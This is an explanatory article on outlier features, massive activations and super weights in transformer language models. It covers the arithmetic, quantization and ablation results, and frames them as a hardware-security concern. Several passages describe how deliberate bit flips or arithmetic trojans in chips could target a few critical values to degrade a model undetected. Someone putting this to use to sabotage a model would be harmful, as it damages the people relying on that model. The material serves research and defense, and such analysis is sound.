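# Massive activations, outlier features and super weights, and what they mean for tampered AI hardware

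## How a language model computes, and where hardware could corrupt it

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It computes each prediction with billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets once and the program reuses for every text. Researchers have found that a few of the numbers in this computation matter far more than the others. An outlier feature is a position in the model's working vector that holds unusually large values for many tokens in many layers. A massive activation is a single computed value, at one token and one position, that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of the values around it. A super weight is a single parameter whose removal alone ruins the model's output.

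People study these values mostly to compress models or understand their inner workings, but the values also matter for hardware security. Language models run on specialised chips, and the firm that designs a chip often pays another firm to make it. If much of a model's behaviour depends on a few values, a small malicious change to a chip's arithmetic might do more harm than the model's size suggests. To judge that argument, readers need to know something about what the chip computes, how researchers measure damage, and how a value can be corrupted.

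### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share a structure and differ in their weights. The description here follows Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, because later open models such as Qwen and Mistral reuse many of its design choices (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*).

A language model first uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, called the hidden state or residual stream. This vector has 2,048 entries in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model examined in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A feature dimension, or channel, is a fixed position in the vector, and an activation is the value at that position for one token. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes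 an update from a normalized copy of the hidden state and adds that update to the original.

The normalization in Llama models is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization. For a hidden state $x$ with $d$ entries, entry $j$ becomes

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{g_j\,x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $g_j$ is a learned gain and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of an older method, which also subtracts the mean. They dropped the subtraction and found comparable performance with 7 to 64 percent less running time.

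The formula divides every entry by the same number, so one very large entry shrinks all the rest. Suppose 2,047 entries have size 1 and the last has size 1,000, with all gains at 1. The divisor is then about 22, so the large entry becomes about 45 and every other entry becomes about 0.045.

The attention block moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's normalized hidden state into a query, a key and a value, and they do so separately for several parallel "heads". Within a head, the program takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores $s_i$ into positive weights that sum to one:

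$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors. A fourth matrix combines the heads' outputs into one update of 2,048 numbers, which the layer adds to the hidden state.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. After a second RMSNorm, two matrices (the gate and up projections) each widen the vector, in LLaMA-3.2-1B from 2,048 to 8,192 entries. The gate vector passes through the function $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The program then multiplies the two wide vectors entry by entry, and a last matrix, the down projection, maps the product back to 2,048 entries. With $h$ for the normalized input and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the update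 is

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

The layer outputs $x + u + y$, where $x$ is the hidden state that entered it and $u$ is the attention update. Each block only adds to the hidden state, so a very large value added by one block stays there until a later block adds its opposite. This point is central to Sun and colleagues' account. After the last layer, one more normalization and one more matrix produce a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

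### Dot products and the circuits that compute them

The program uses every weight matrix in a layer the same way. It computes each entry of the output as a dot product, multiplying every input by its weight and summing the products. The circuit for this is the multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum.

For the inputs 2, −1 and 4 and the weights 0.5, 3 and 0.25, the products are 1, −3 and 1. Adding them one at a time gives a running sum of 1, then −2, then the result, −1. The down projection of LLaMA-3.2-1B does the same calculation with 8,192 terms for each of its 2,048 outputs, which takes 16.8 million multiply-accumulate steps per token for one matrix in one layer.

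If the third input changes from 4 to 400, the third product becomes 100 and the result becomes 98. A circuit that lost the first product would then return 97, an error of about one percent, while one that lost the third would return −2. When one product dominates the sum, the result depends almost entirely on that one multiplication. This is the arithmetic reason very large activations and weights interest anyone who worries about faulty hardware.

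*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates that one pass through a transformer takes roughly $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables. The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with 7 billion such parameters therefore needs about 14 billion operations per token, plus a usually smaller amount that grows with the length of the text. Normalization, softmax and the other steps add very little to this count. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden et al., 2020) profiled the training of one layer of BERT-large, an older language model, and found that matrix multiplications made up 99.80 percent of the arithmetic. They took only 61 percent of the running time, because the other steps spend much of their time waiting for data. The arithmetic share depends mostly on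 the model's structure, so it should apply to newer systems better than the time share, which reflects the chips and software of 2020.

Chip designers build for this workload. Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), contains grids of up to 256 × 256 multiply-accumulators, each of which passes its running sum to the next, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. A separate vector unit handles softmax and functions such as SiLU.

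Each MAC unit in such a grid processes many weights in turn. The down projection just described has 256 times as many weights as a 256 × 256 grid has units, so on a single grid each unit would process 256 different weights from that matrix before moving on to the next matrix. A defect in one MAC unit can therefore affect products throughout the model, while a defect in one memory cell corrupts only one weight. Errors outside the grid can also spread. For example, a wrong divisor in RMSNorm rescales all 2,048 entries at once, although the division is a negligible part of the arithmetic.

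### How researchers measure damage

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone who picks evenly among five tokens. Lower is better, and a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would score 32,000.

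Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly without worked examples in the prompt. Many of these tests are multiple choice, and the scoring program picks the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The program therefore gets an answer even from a model that can no longer write a sentence. Such a model is right about half the time with two options and about a quarter of the time with four.

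In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed one weight from Llama-7B, and the model then produced gibberish. It still scored 56 percent on WinoGrande, but that test has two options per question, so guessing would score about 50 percent. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, it scored 0.5 percent. The model lost nearly all the ability measured by the seven tests used. Its average fell from 70 to 35 percent, and guessing on the six multiple-choice tests while failing LAMBADA entirely would give about 29 percent.

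Damage is also hard to detect on tests where a model scores near chance. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected hardware errors into three models and saw little effect on tests in languages that the models already handled poorly. They attributed this to the weak baseline rather than to robustness, since a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

Researchers learn what a model depends on through ablation, which means setting a value to zero or another constant and measuring the effect. The result can depend on which constant they choose. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that zeroing the massive activations in two Llama models ruined them, while replacing the same values with their averages did no measurable harm. Zeroing shows that a model needs something at that place, but researchers have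 to compare it with substituting the average to learn whether the value must vary from text to text.

Leverage is the change in a model's output quality per value altered. In LLaMA2-13B, the larger of the two models in those 2024 experiments, zeroing two massive activations cut mean zero-shot accuracy from 71.9 to 37.5 percent, or about 17 points per value. Zeroing two activations of ordinary size did not reduce accuracy. The 17-point figure is an average and does not show whether one of the two values caused most of the drop. It also has a ceiling, because accuracy cannot fall much below chance, and 37.5 percent is already at that level. Leverage also does not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to reach the value.

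Quantization, the storage or multiplication of numbers in fewer bits, is a deliberate loss of precision that makes models cheaper to run. In the simple version that Yu and colleagues describe, the program divides the range between the smallest and largest value into equal steps and rounds each value to the nearest one. The step size with $N$ bits is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max - \min}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

With 8 bits there are 127 steps. For values between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.016, which is fine enough for most purposes. If the group also includes a single value of 1,000, the step grows to about 7.9 and all the ordinary values round to the same number. Engineers who compress models therefore encountered extreme values early.

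### Four ways a value can change

Experiments on "corrupted" models cover several different events, and a result for one of them does not automatically hold for another.

| Change | What changes | How long it lasts | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A weight or activation, in software | As long as the researcher runs the altered model | A researcher, who picks the value |
| Random hardware fault | A bit in a computed result or in memory | One pass for a computed result; until the next reload for a stored weight | Nobody |
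| Deliberate bit flip | A chosen bit of a stored weight | Until the next reload of the weights | An attacker who can disturb the machine's memory |
| Arithmetic trojan | The chip's arithmetic circuits | The life of the chip, though it may act only under certain conditions | Someone with access to the chip's design or manufacture |

Ablation sets a value to zero, which hardware faults rarely do. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, which is harmless almost anywhere. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768, which is very different from zero, so an ablation is at best a rough guide to what a flipped bit would do.

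Huang and colleagues attribute random faults to high-energy particles or the decay of the silicon. They separate faults in computation, which corrupt an activation during a single pass, from faults in memory, which corrupt a weight for every pass that follows. In their tests, the longer-lasting memory faults lowered scores more. The three models averaged 42.4 percent without faults on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. One flipped bit in a computation while the model processed the prompt lowered the average to 40.2 percent, and one flipped bit in a stored weight lowered it to 38.2 percent. Many memories have extra check bits that repair single flips, but not every graphics chip or on-chip memory is fully protected.

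A deliberate flip in a stored weight can be physically identical to a random one, but an attacker with a copy of the model can search for the most damaging bit to flip. Random faults land anywhere, so their average effect describes the typical bit. A low average is therefore no evidence that the most damaging flip would do little harm.

An arithmetic trojan leaves the stored weights intact, so comparing the weights in memory with a clean copy would not detect it. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) trace the danger to the "fabless" business model, in which firms design chips but leave the manufacturing to others. They demonstrated their attack on small image classifiers. Someone who plants a trojan controls a circuit that many weights pass through, which is different from being able to change one particular weight in memory.

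How much harm any of these changes does depends on how a model's computation is distributed across its parameters, and the evidence on this seems to conflict. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), models that lost 30 to 50 percent of their parameters performed almost as well as before at turning text into vectors for search and comparison, although they were trained further after the cut, which a model hit by a hardware fault is not. Llama-7B, however, stopped working after losing a single weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports no harm from zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it, so size alone does not identify the weights that matter. These results raise the questions of how a model with so many spare parameters can depend on a single one, and whether someone who controls only a chip's arithmetic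 could exploit that.

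## Outlier features: dimensions that are large for most tokens

Researchers first noticed critical dimensions in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once and learns by guessing masked words. Each layer ends with LayerNorm, the older normalization that also subtracts the mean. LayerNorm multiplies each dimension by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias, so setting both to zero for one dimension removes it from the layer's output for every token.

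*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reports two outlier dimensions, numbers 308 and 381, among the 768 in BERT-base. In each, LayerNorm's scale and bias both lie at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the model's 12 layers. Zeroing the scale and bias of both dimensions in every layer changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity rose from about 10 to about 93. Zeroing two random dimensions instead gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, zeroing two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85 and perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600.

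The damage from removing each dimension varied by task. On a test of rating how similar two sentences are, BERT-base lost 23.4 points without dimension 308 and 4.4 without dimension 381. On a test of spotting ungrammatical sentences, it lost 2.2 points without dimension 308 and 22.2 without dimension 381. Without both dimensions, it lost 44.1 points on the first test and 32.3 on the second.

Both the size and the position of the parameters mattered, because the model depended on large parameters that sat at the same position in layer after layer. Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the 24 largest biases in the model, wherever they were, together with their scaling factors. This was again 48 parameters, but the loss rose only to 3.42. Zeroing the two outlier dimensions in just the first or just the last layer also did little harm.

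BERT-base lost at most 2.9 points on any task when the researchers zeroed the two dimensions before training it on that task, rather than afterwards. The rest of the network could therefore largely compensate for the missing dimensions with further training, but a finished model running on a faulty chip doesn't get that training.

GPT-2, which predicts the next token as current models do, was harder to damage. Disabling one dimension in its 770-million-parameter version raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once raised perplexity more than 300-fold. A test that disables only one dimension can miss a model's dependence on several.

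Kovaleva and colleagues already saw a security problem in this. An attacker who altered a few parameters could degrade a model without breaking it, and the owner might be slow to notice. They recommended comparing checksums of the model file with a securely stored copy, but this check would not detect an arithmetic trojan.

### Word frequency as a possible cause

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment over five training runs. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 84.5 to 58.4 percent when they removed the two dimensions, and did not change when they removed two random ones. The drop is about half a percentage point per removed parameter. But each of those parameters acts on every token, so the number of altered activations grows with the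 text's length.

In both dimensions, the size of a token's value correlated with how often that token occurs in the training data, much more strongly than in random dimensions. When the researchers zeroed the two dimensions, BERT guessed common words too often and rare words not often enough. In the intact model, many attention heads give most of their weight to a few tokens, such as punctuation and the separator that marks the end of a text segment. Zeroing the dimensions eliminated this pattern.

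To test whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text:

| Training text | MNLI accuracy, full model | Without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

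Removing any one outlier did little harm to the model with the flatter word distribution, which supports the frequency explanation. It was also the worst model, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the difference. The middle row is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory, since making the most frequent special token ten times rarer made the outlier more important. The researchers suggest that this model depended more on its outlier because it had only one whose removal was damaging. They found no outliers in a protein-sequence model or an audio model, both of which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. An image model did have outliers, and removing two of them lowered its accuracy on a 100-category test from 92.5 to 84.9 percent.

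### The definition in LLM.int8()

The standard definition of an outlier feature comes from work on compression. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, wanted to run models of up to 175 billion parameters with 8-bit multiplication and no loss of quality. They examined ten next-token models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters, looking at the hidden state where it enters the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrices. A dimension is an outlier feature if it meets three conditions:

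- its values reach a magnitude of at least 6
- this happens in at least 25 percent of the layers
- it happens at no fewer than 6 percent of the token positions.

Dettmers and colleagues chose the thresholds for practical reasons. They picked 6 because 8-bit arithmetic stopped doing harm once they handled every dimension with values that large separately. They set the other two thresholds so that only one dimension would qualify in their smallest model, where outliers appear irregularly. The choice matters less in large models, because a dimension tends to have outliers in most layers or in none.

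In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in only 6 dimensions. The most common outlier typically had values between −44 and −35, while values in ordinary dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. Massive activations are even larger but occur at only a few tokens.

Setting these dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, even though no model had more than 7 of them. A model with a perplexity of 13, for example, would rise to between 91 and 143. Zeroing 7 random dimensions raised perplexity by only about 0.1 percent. Zeroing the outlier dimensions also made attention less focused, lowering the largest attention weight from an average of about 40 percent to about 20 percent. Zeroing random dimensions lowered it by at most 0.3 percent.

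The control zeroes the same number of dimensions but changes their values much less. Setting a value of −40 to zero shifts it by 40, while setting an ordinary value to zero shifts it by 3.5 at most. Part of the gap may arise because the larger change gives the model activations far unlike any it produced in training. The LLM.int8() experiments only set values to zero. They didn't also test setting them to their averages, as Sun and colleagues did for massive activations.

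For hardware, the number of altered values matters as much as the number of dimensions. The experiment zeroed only six dimensions, but it did so for every token, so each altered value had far less effect on average than in the Llama experiment described earlier, where zeroing two activations ruined the model. The ablation doesn't measure the effect of corrupting just one of the 150,000 outlier values.

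### A jump at 6.7 billion parameters?

LLM.int8() is best known for the claim that outlier features spread suddenly through a model as it grows, but the paper also reports that they rise smoothly and exponentially as perplexity falls. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers jumps from 65 to 100 percent, and the share of affected token positions from 35 to 75 percent. Simple 8-bit methods begin to fail at about the same size. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, and that size is only one factor in this.

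Their own data for the individual models make the jump look less certain:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Token positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fairseq | 125 million | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| fairseq | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| fairseq | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| fairseq | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
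| fairseq | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

The step from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters compares GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, with a model that Meta trained using its fairseq software. Meta's series has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so a gradual rise over that range would look the same as a sudden jump. The smooth curve against perplexity is not fully convincing either, because the share of affected layers falls between the models with perplexities of 15.9 and 14.4 and still jumps between 13.8 and 13.3. The number of outlier features is steadier and never falls as perplexity improves. Ten models from three developers can show that larger and better models tended to have more widespread outliers, but they cannot locate a threshold.

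### Why 8-bit arithmetic fails, and the remedy

Dettmers and colleagues mostly used a symmetric form of quantization, which differs slightly from the formula given earlier. The program finds the largest magnitude in a group of numbers, assigns it the integer 127, and scales everything else in proportion:

$$q = \text{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max|x|}\right)$$

One integer step therefore equals $\max|x|/127$. If the largest value is 60, which is realistic for the 13-billion-parameter model, the step is about 0.47. A value of 0.2 becomes $127 \times 0.2/60 = 0.42$, which rounds to zero, as does every value smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude. If the largest value were 3.5, the step would be about 0.028, and 0.2 would become the integer 7, which represents 0.193.

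Rounding barely changes the outlier, because an error of at most half a step is 0.4 percent of 60. Giving each token its own scale does not preserve the small values, because an outlier feature is large for most tokens and so makes most of the scales too coarse. A separate scale for each dimension would isolate the outliers, but the circuit adds up products across dimensions and can only add integers that share a scale.

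The remedy in LLM.int8() is to split the multiplication. For each matrix, the program collects the dimensions with at least one value above the threshold of 6 into a set $O$. It multiplies those in 16-bit floating point and all the others in 8-bit integers, then adds the two results:

$$XW \approx \sum_{h \in O} X_h W_h + S \cdot \sum_{h \notin O} \hat{X}_h \hat{W}_h$$

Here $X_h$ holds the values of dimension $h$ for all tokens, $W_h$ is the matching row of the weight matrix, the hats mark 8-bit integers, and $S$ converts the integer result back to the original scale. More than 99.9 percent of the values still go through 8-bit multiplication. In the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 12.45 at full precision, 16.48 with 8-bit multiplication and separate scales for each token, and 12.45 again with the split.

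The split takes time. For the first feed-forward matrix of a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the method ran at 0.86 times the speed of ordinary 16-bit multiplication, but for a model with 175 billion parameters it ran at 1.8 times the 16-bit speed. Other methods avoid the split by rotating the hidden state, which spreads each large value over many dimensions.

The split keeps the outliers precise and also stops the small values from rounding to zero, so the recovered perplexity does not show which of the two mattered more. Dettmers and colleagues say that even tiny errors in the outlier features do great harm, but this result does not prove it. The compression results therefore leave open whether a chip that makes small errors in large products would do much harm.

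### Training choices that produce outliers

Outliers seem to depend on how a model is trained as well as on its size. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested this at the AI company Cohere by training models with the same architecture and different settings. They measured how much accuracy a 6-billion-parameter model lost when converted to 8-bit integers. The loss was 0.09 percent with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 1.36 percent with weak weight decay. Limiting the size of each training update also reduced the loss, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, increased it.

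The number format used in training also mattered. The two common 16-bit formats are fp16, which has 5 exponent bits, and bf16, which has 8 and so covers a much wider range. Training in fp16 rather than bf16 made the rounding error in one layer's activations 6.9 times as large. This is consistent with a puzzling difference between two public models of similar size. OPT-175B, trained in fp16, is hard to quantize, while BLOOM-176B, trained in bf16, is much easier.

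With the best settings, Ahmadian and colleagues trained a model of 52 billion parameters whose average score changed by less than 0.3 percent after simple 8-bit conversion. For OPT-66B, the closest model in Meta's OPT series, they cite a drop of about 42 percent on a similar set of tests. A threshold of 6 was too high to identify outlier features in any of their variants. These results are strong evidence that large models can avoid severe outliers, but weaker evidence about what causes them, because the drops in score in the weight-decay experiment were far smaller than OPT's.

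He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, varied the architecture and the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. They needed a measure that does not depend on a fixed threshold. For each dimension $j$ they computed $s_j$, the root mean square of its values over all tokens, and then the kurtosis over all $d$ dimensions:

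$$\text{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

The result is 1 when all dimensions are equally large and approaches $d$ when one dominates. If 767 of 768 dimensions have size 1 and the other has size 40, the result is about 351.

Kovaleva et al. had attributed BERT's outliers to the scaling factors and biases in LayerNorm, but He et al. found that outliers appear even without these parameters. They compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version of RMSNorm with no learned parameters. All three produced outliers, and the last had the highest kurtosis. Removing normalization from the blocks greatly reduced the outliers. To keep training stable without it, they scaled down each block's update and controlled the attention scores separately. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis rose above 600 in the standard model but stayed below 10 in the altered one, with about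 the same training loss. Those runs covered only 6 billion tokens, a small fraction of what commercial models train on.

The choice of optimizer had a comparable effect. AdamW, the usual optimizer, gives each parameter its own step size. SOAP, a newer one, does this after rotating the parameters into different coordinates, so it does not single out individual dimensions in the same way. In a 125-million-parameter model with standard LayerNorm, switching from AdamW to SOAP at the same learning rate lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Perplexity after 8-bit conversion fell from 59.0 to 16.4, and full-precision perplexity improved slightly, from 15.4 to 14.8.

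He and colleagues also derived an identity that links outliers to how alike the tokens' hidden states are. Let $X$ be the matrix with one row for each of $n$ tokens, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\cdot\text{Kurt} + \sum_{i \neq j} (X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} (XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right side sums the squared dot products between tokens' hidden states, so it grows as the states become more similar. Either the kurtosis or the correlations between dimensions, on the left side, must then grow too. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar hidden states. The identity does not show whether similar hidden states cause outliers or the reverse. A dimension that is roughly −40 for every token would itself make all the hidden states similar.

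Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, a 2025 method described in *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), combines these ideas at a larger scale. It uses the optimizer Muon, a simpler normalization and an extra projection of the embeddings. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens tolerated 4-bit conversion much better than one trained with Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. According to the survey, the experiment does not separate the optimizer's contribution from that of the architecture.

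### Do newer models depend on them?

The models in LLM.int8() date from 2022 or earlier, and the training studies suggest that newer models may not have the same outliers. Later papers often assume that they do. For example, *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) describes outliers as typically tied to particular channels, but the work it cites for this is from 2022 and 2023.

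In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) removed the channel with the largest values from each of two newer models with nearly the same architecture, then tested both on a small set of school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B predicts one token after another, while LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps. Removing channel 291 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 83 to 79 percent, while removing channel 3848 lowered LLaDA-8B's from 83 percent to zero. LLaDA-8B answered a question about the price of glasses by repeating the word "buy".

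LLaDA-8B's critical channel is a clear example of an outlier feature. It is large at all token positions through roughly the first half of the layers, and up to five times as large as the next-largest channel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five largest channels have similar magnitudes and the top one changes from layer to layer, so removing a single channel is a much milder test for Llama than for LLaDA. GPT-2 also seemed robust until Kovaleva and colleagues disabled six dimensions at once. Conzelmann and colleagues report no such test for Llama.

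LLaDA-8B was nevertheless more robust to compression than Llama-3.1-8B. Storing the weights in 3 bits lowered LLaDA-8B's GSM8K score by 1.8 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's by 64.7 percent. A model can evidently tolerate small errors spread over all its weights and still fail when it loses one channel, so good results after quantization don't guarantee that it will withstand a fault in a critical channel.

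It is unclear how common such a channel is. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute LLaDA's unusual behaviour to diffusion training. They trained two models of 160 million parameters that differed only in the training objective. The diffusion version had the same redundancy in its early layers but no dominant channel, and they attribute this to its small size. DREAM-7B, a diffusion model made by further training of Qwen-2.5-7B, closely resembles its parent. LLaDA-8B was the only large diffusion model trained from scratch that they knew of, so the evidence for total collapse comes from one model. They write that extreme values in ordinary next-token models appear only at specific tokens or positions. A search for dimensions that are large everywhere could therefore miss the values that matter most in Llama.

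## Massive activations: a few huge values that act as constants

Sun and colleagues, who introduced the term "massive activation" in 2024, found these values by examining the hidden state token by token. For a short sentence, each layer of LLaMA2-7B outputs about 40,000 values. Their median size is about 0.2, but the two largest are 2,622 and 1,547.

Sun and colleagues loosely define a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. They exclude the fifth-largest value in LLaMA2-7B, which is 157 but nearly 800 times the median. The exact cutoff hardly matters in this model, since the tenth-largest value is only 46 and 99 percent of all values are below about 1.1.

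| Model | Two largest values | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token; the first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

LLaMA2-7B normally has four massive activations per text, in two dimensions at each of two tokens. A text without a full stop or newline has only two. Sun and colleagues suggest that the first token is a convenient place for these values because every later token can attend to it, and that punctuation has so little meaning that overwriting it loses little information. The values kept roughly the same sizes and positions in the chat versions of the Llama models they examined.

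Massive activations often appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they first occur in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then fade. In LLaMA2-13B they appear at layer 4 of 40. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that a single layer generates them in models of different sizes and families, and in some models the source is a single super weight. But *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual build-up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT, and values that keep growing from layer to layer in several Gemma models.

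### How they differ from outlier features

A massive activation is a single number, while an outlier feature is a whole dimension, so massive activations could occur within outlier features. To check whether they do, Sun and colleagues applied the LLM.int8() definition of an outlier feature to 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each, counting a dimension if it met the thresholds in more than 90 of the texts. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations.

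The definitions alone make some separation between outlier features and massive activations likely. A dimension has to reach a magnitude of 6 at about 246 of the 4,096 tokens to qualify as an outlier feature, whereas a massive activation in these two models occurs at one or two tokens. Dimension 1415 could still have qualified if it had also been moderately large at hundreds of other tokens, but it was not. Conversely, MAE ViT-L, an image model, has no massive activations, but its dimension 927 is large for every token.

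Massive activations and outlier features also need different remedies in compression. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, converted the weights and activations of LLaMA-2-7B to 4 bits, using a fixed scale for each set of activations. Simple rounding raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5,860. Rotating the hidden state, which works well against outlier features, lowered it only to 425. When they also replaced the massive activations with precomputed values, perplexity fell to 6.31.

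An outlier feature leads to large products at most tokens, but a massive activation does so at only a few, so a hardware fault at a random moment will probably miss a massive activation. However, later tokens draw on the first token through attention, so an error there can affect the rest of the text.

### Setting them to zero or to their average

Sun and colleagues tested what the massive activations do by overwriting them. They ran LLaMA2-7B normally up to layer 2, where the values first appear, overwrote the values once, and ran the remaining layers unchanged. They set the values to zero in one version and to their averages over 100 unrelated texts in another.

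| Change to LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, PG-19 | Mean accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |

Guessing on these five tests would give about 40 percent, so the model with zeroed values had lost all measurable ability. Its perplexity was probably reported as infinite because it was too large for the computer's number format. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model and measured a perplexity of 8,977, which still makes the model useless in practice. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing only two values at layer 4 raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729.

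Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did no harm, but this control has the same weakness as the one for outlier features, because it changes each value by only about 0.2. It is more informative to compare setting the massive activations to zero with setting them to their average, because both overwrite the same values.

Predictions stayed the same when a massive activation was replaced with an average from other texts. The replacement erases any differences in its value between texts, which should have made predictions worse if later layers used those differences as information about the text. Later layers therefore need the value to be large but don't need it to vary. This is why Sun and colleagues compare it to a bias, the constant $b$ in a formula such as $y = Wx + b$, which is the same for every input $x$.

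The normalization step helps explain why zeroing massive activations is so destructive. Suppose a token in LLaMA2-7B has the values 2,557 and −1,507, the averages of the two largest activations, in two of its 4,096 dimensions. RMSNorm divides everything by about 46, so the two large values become about 55 and −32, and an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. If the other dimensions have a root mean square of 0.3, zeroing the two large values lowers the divisor from 46 to 0.3. Every other dimension then becomes about 150 times larger, so the next block receives an almost entirely different vector for that token.

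A wrong normalization weight can do similar damage. Earlier work cited by Sun and colleagues found an unusually large normalization weight in LLaMA2-13B and showed that the model failed without it. That weight is in dimension 2100, where one of the model's massive activations also occurs.

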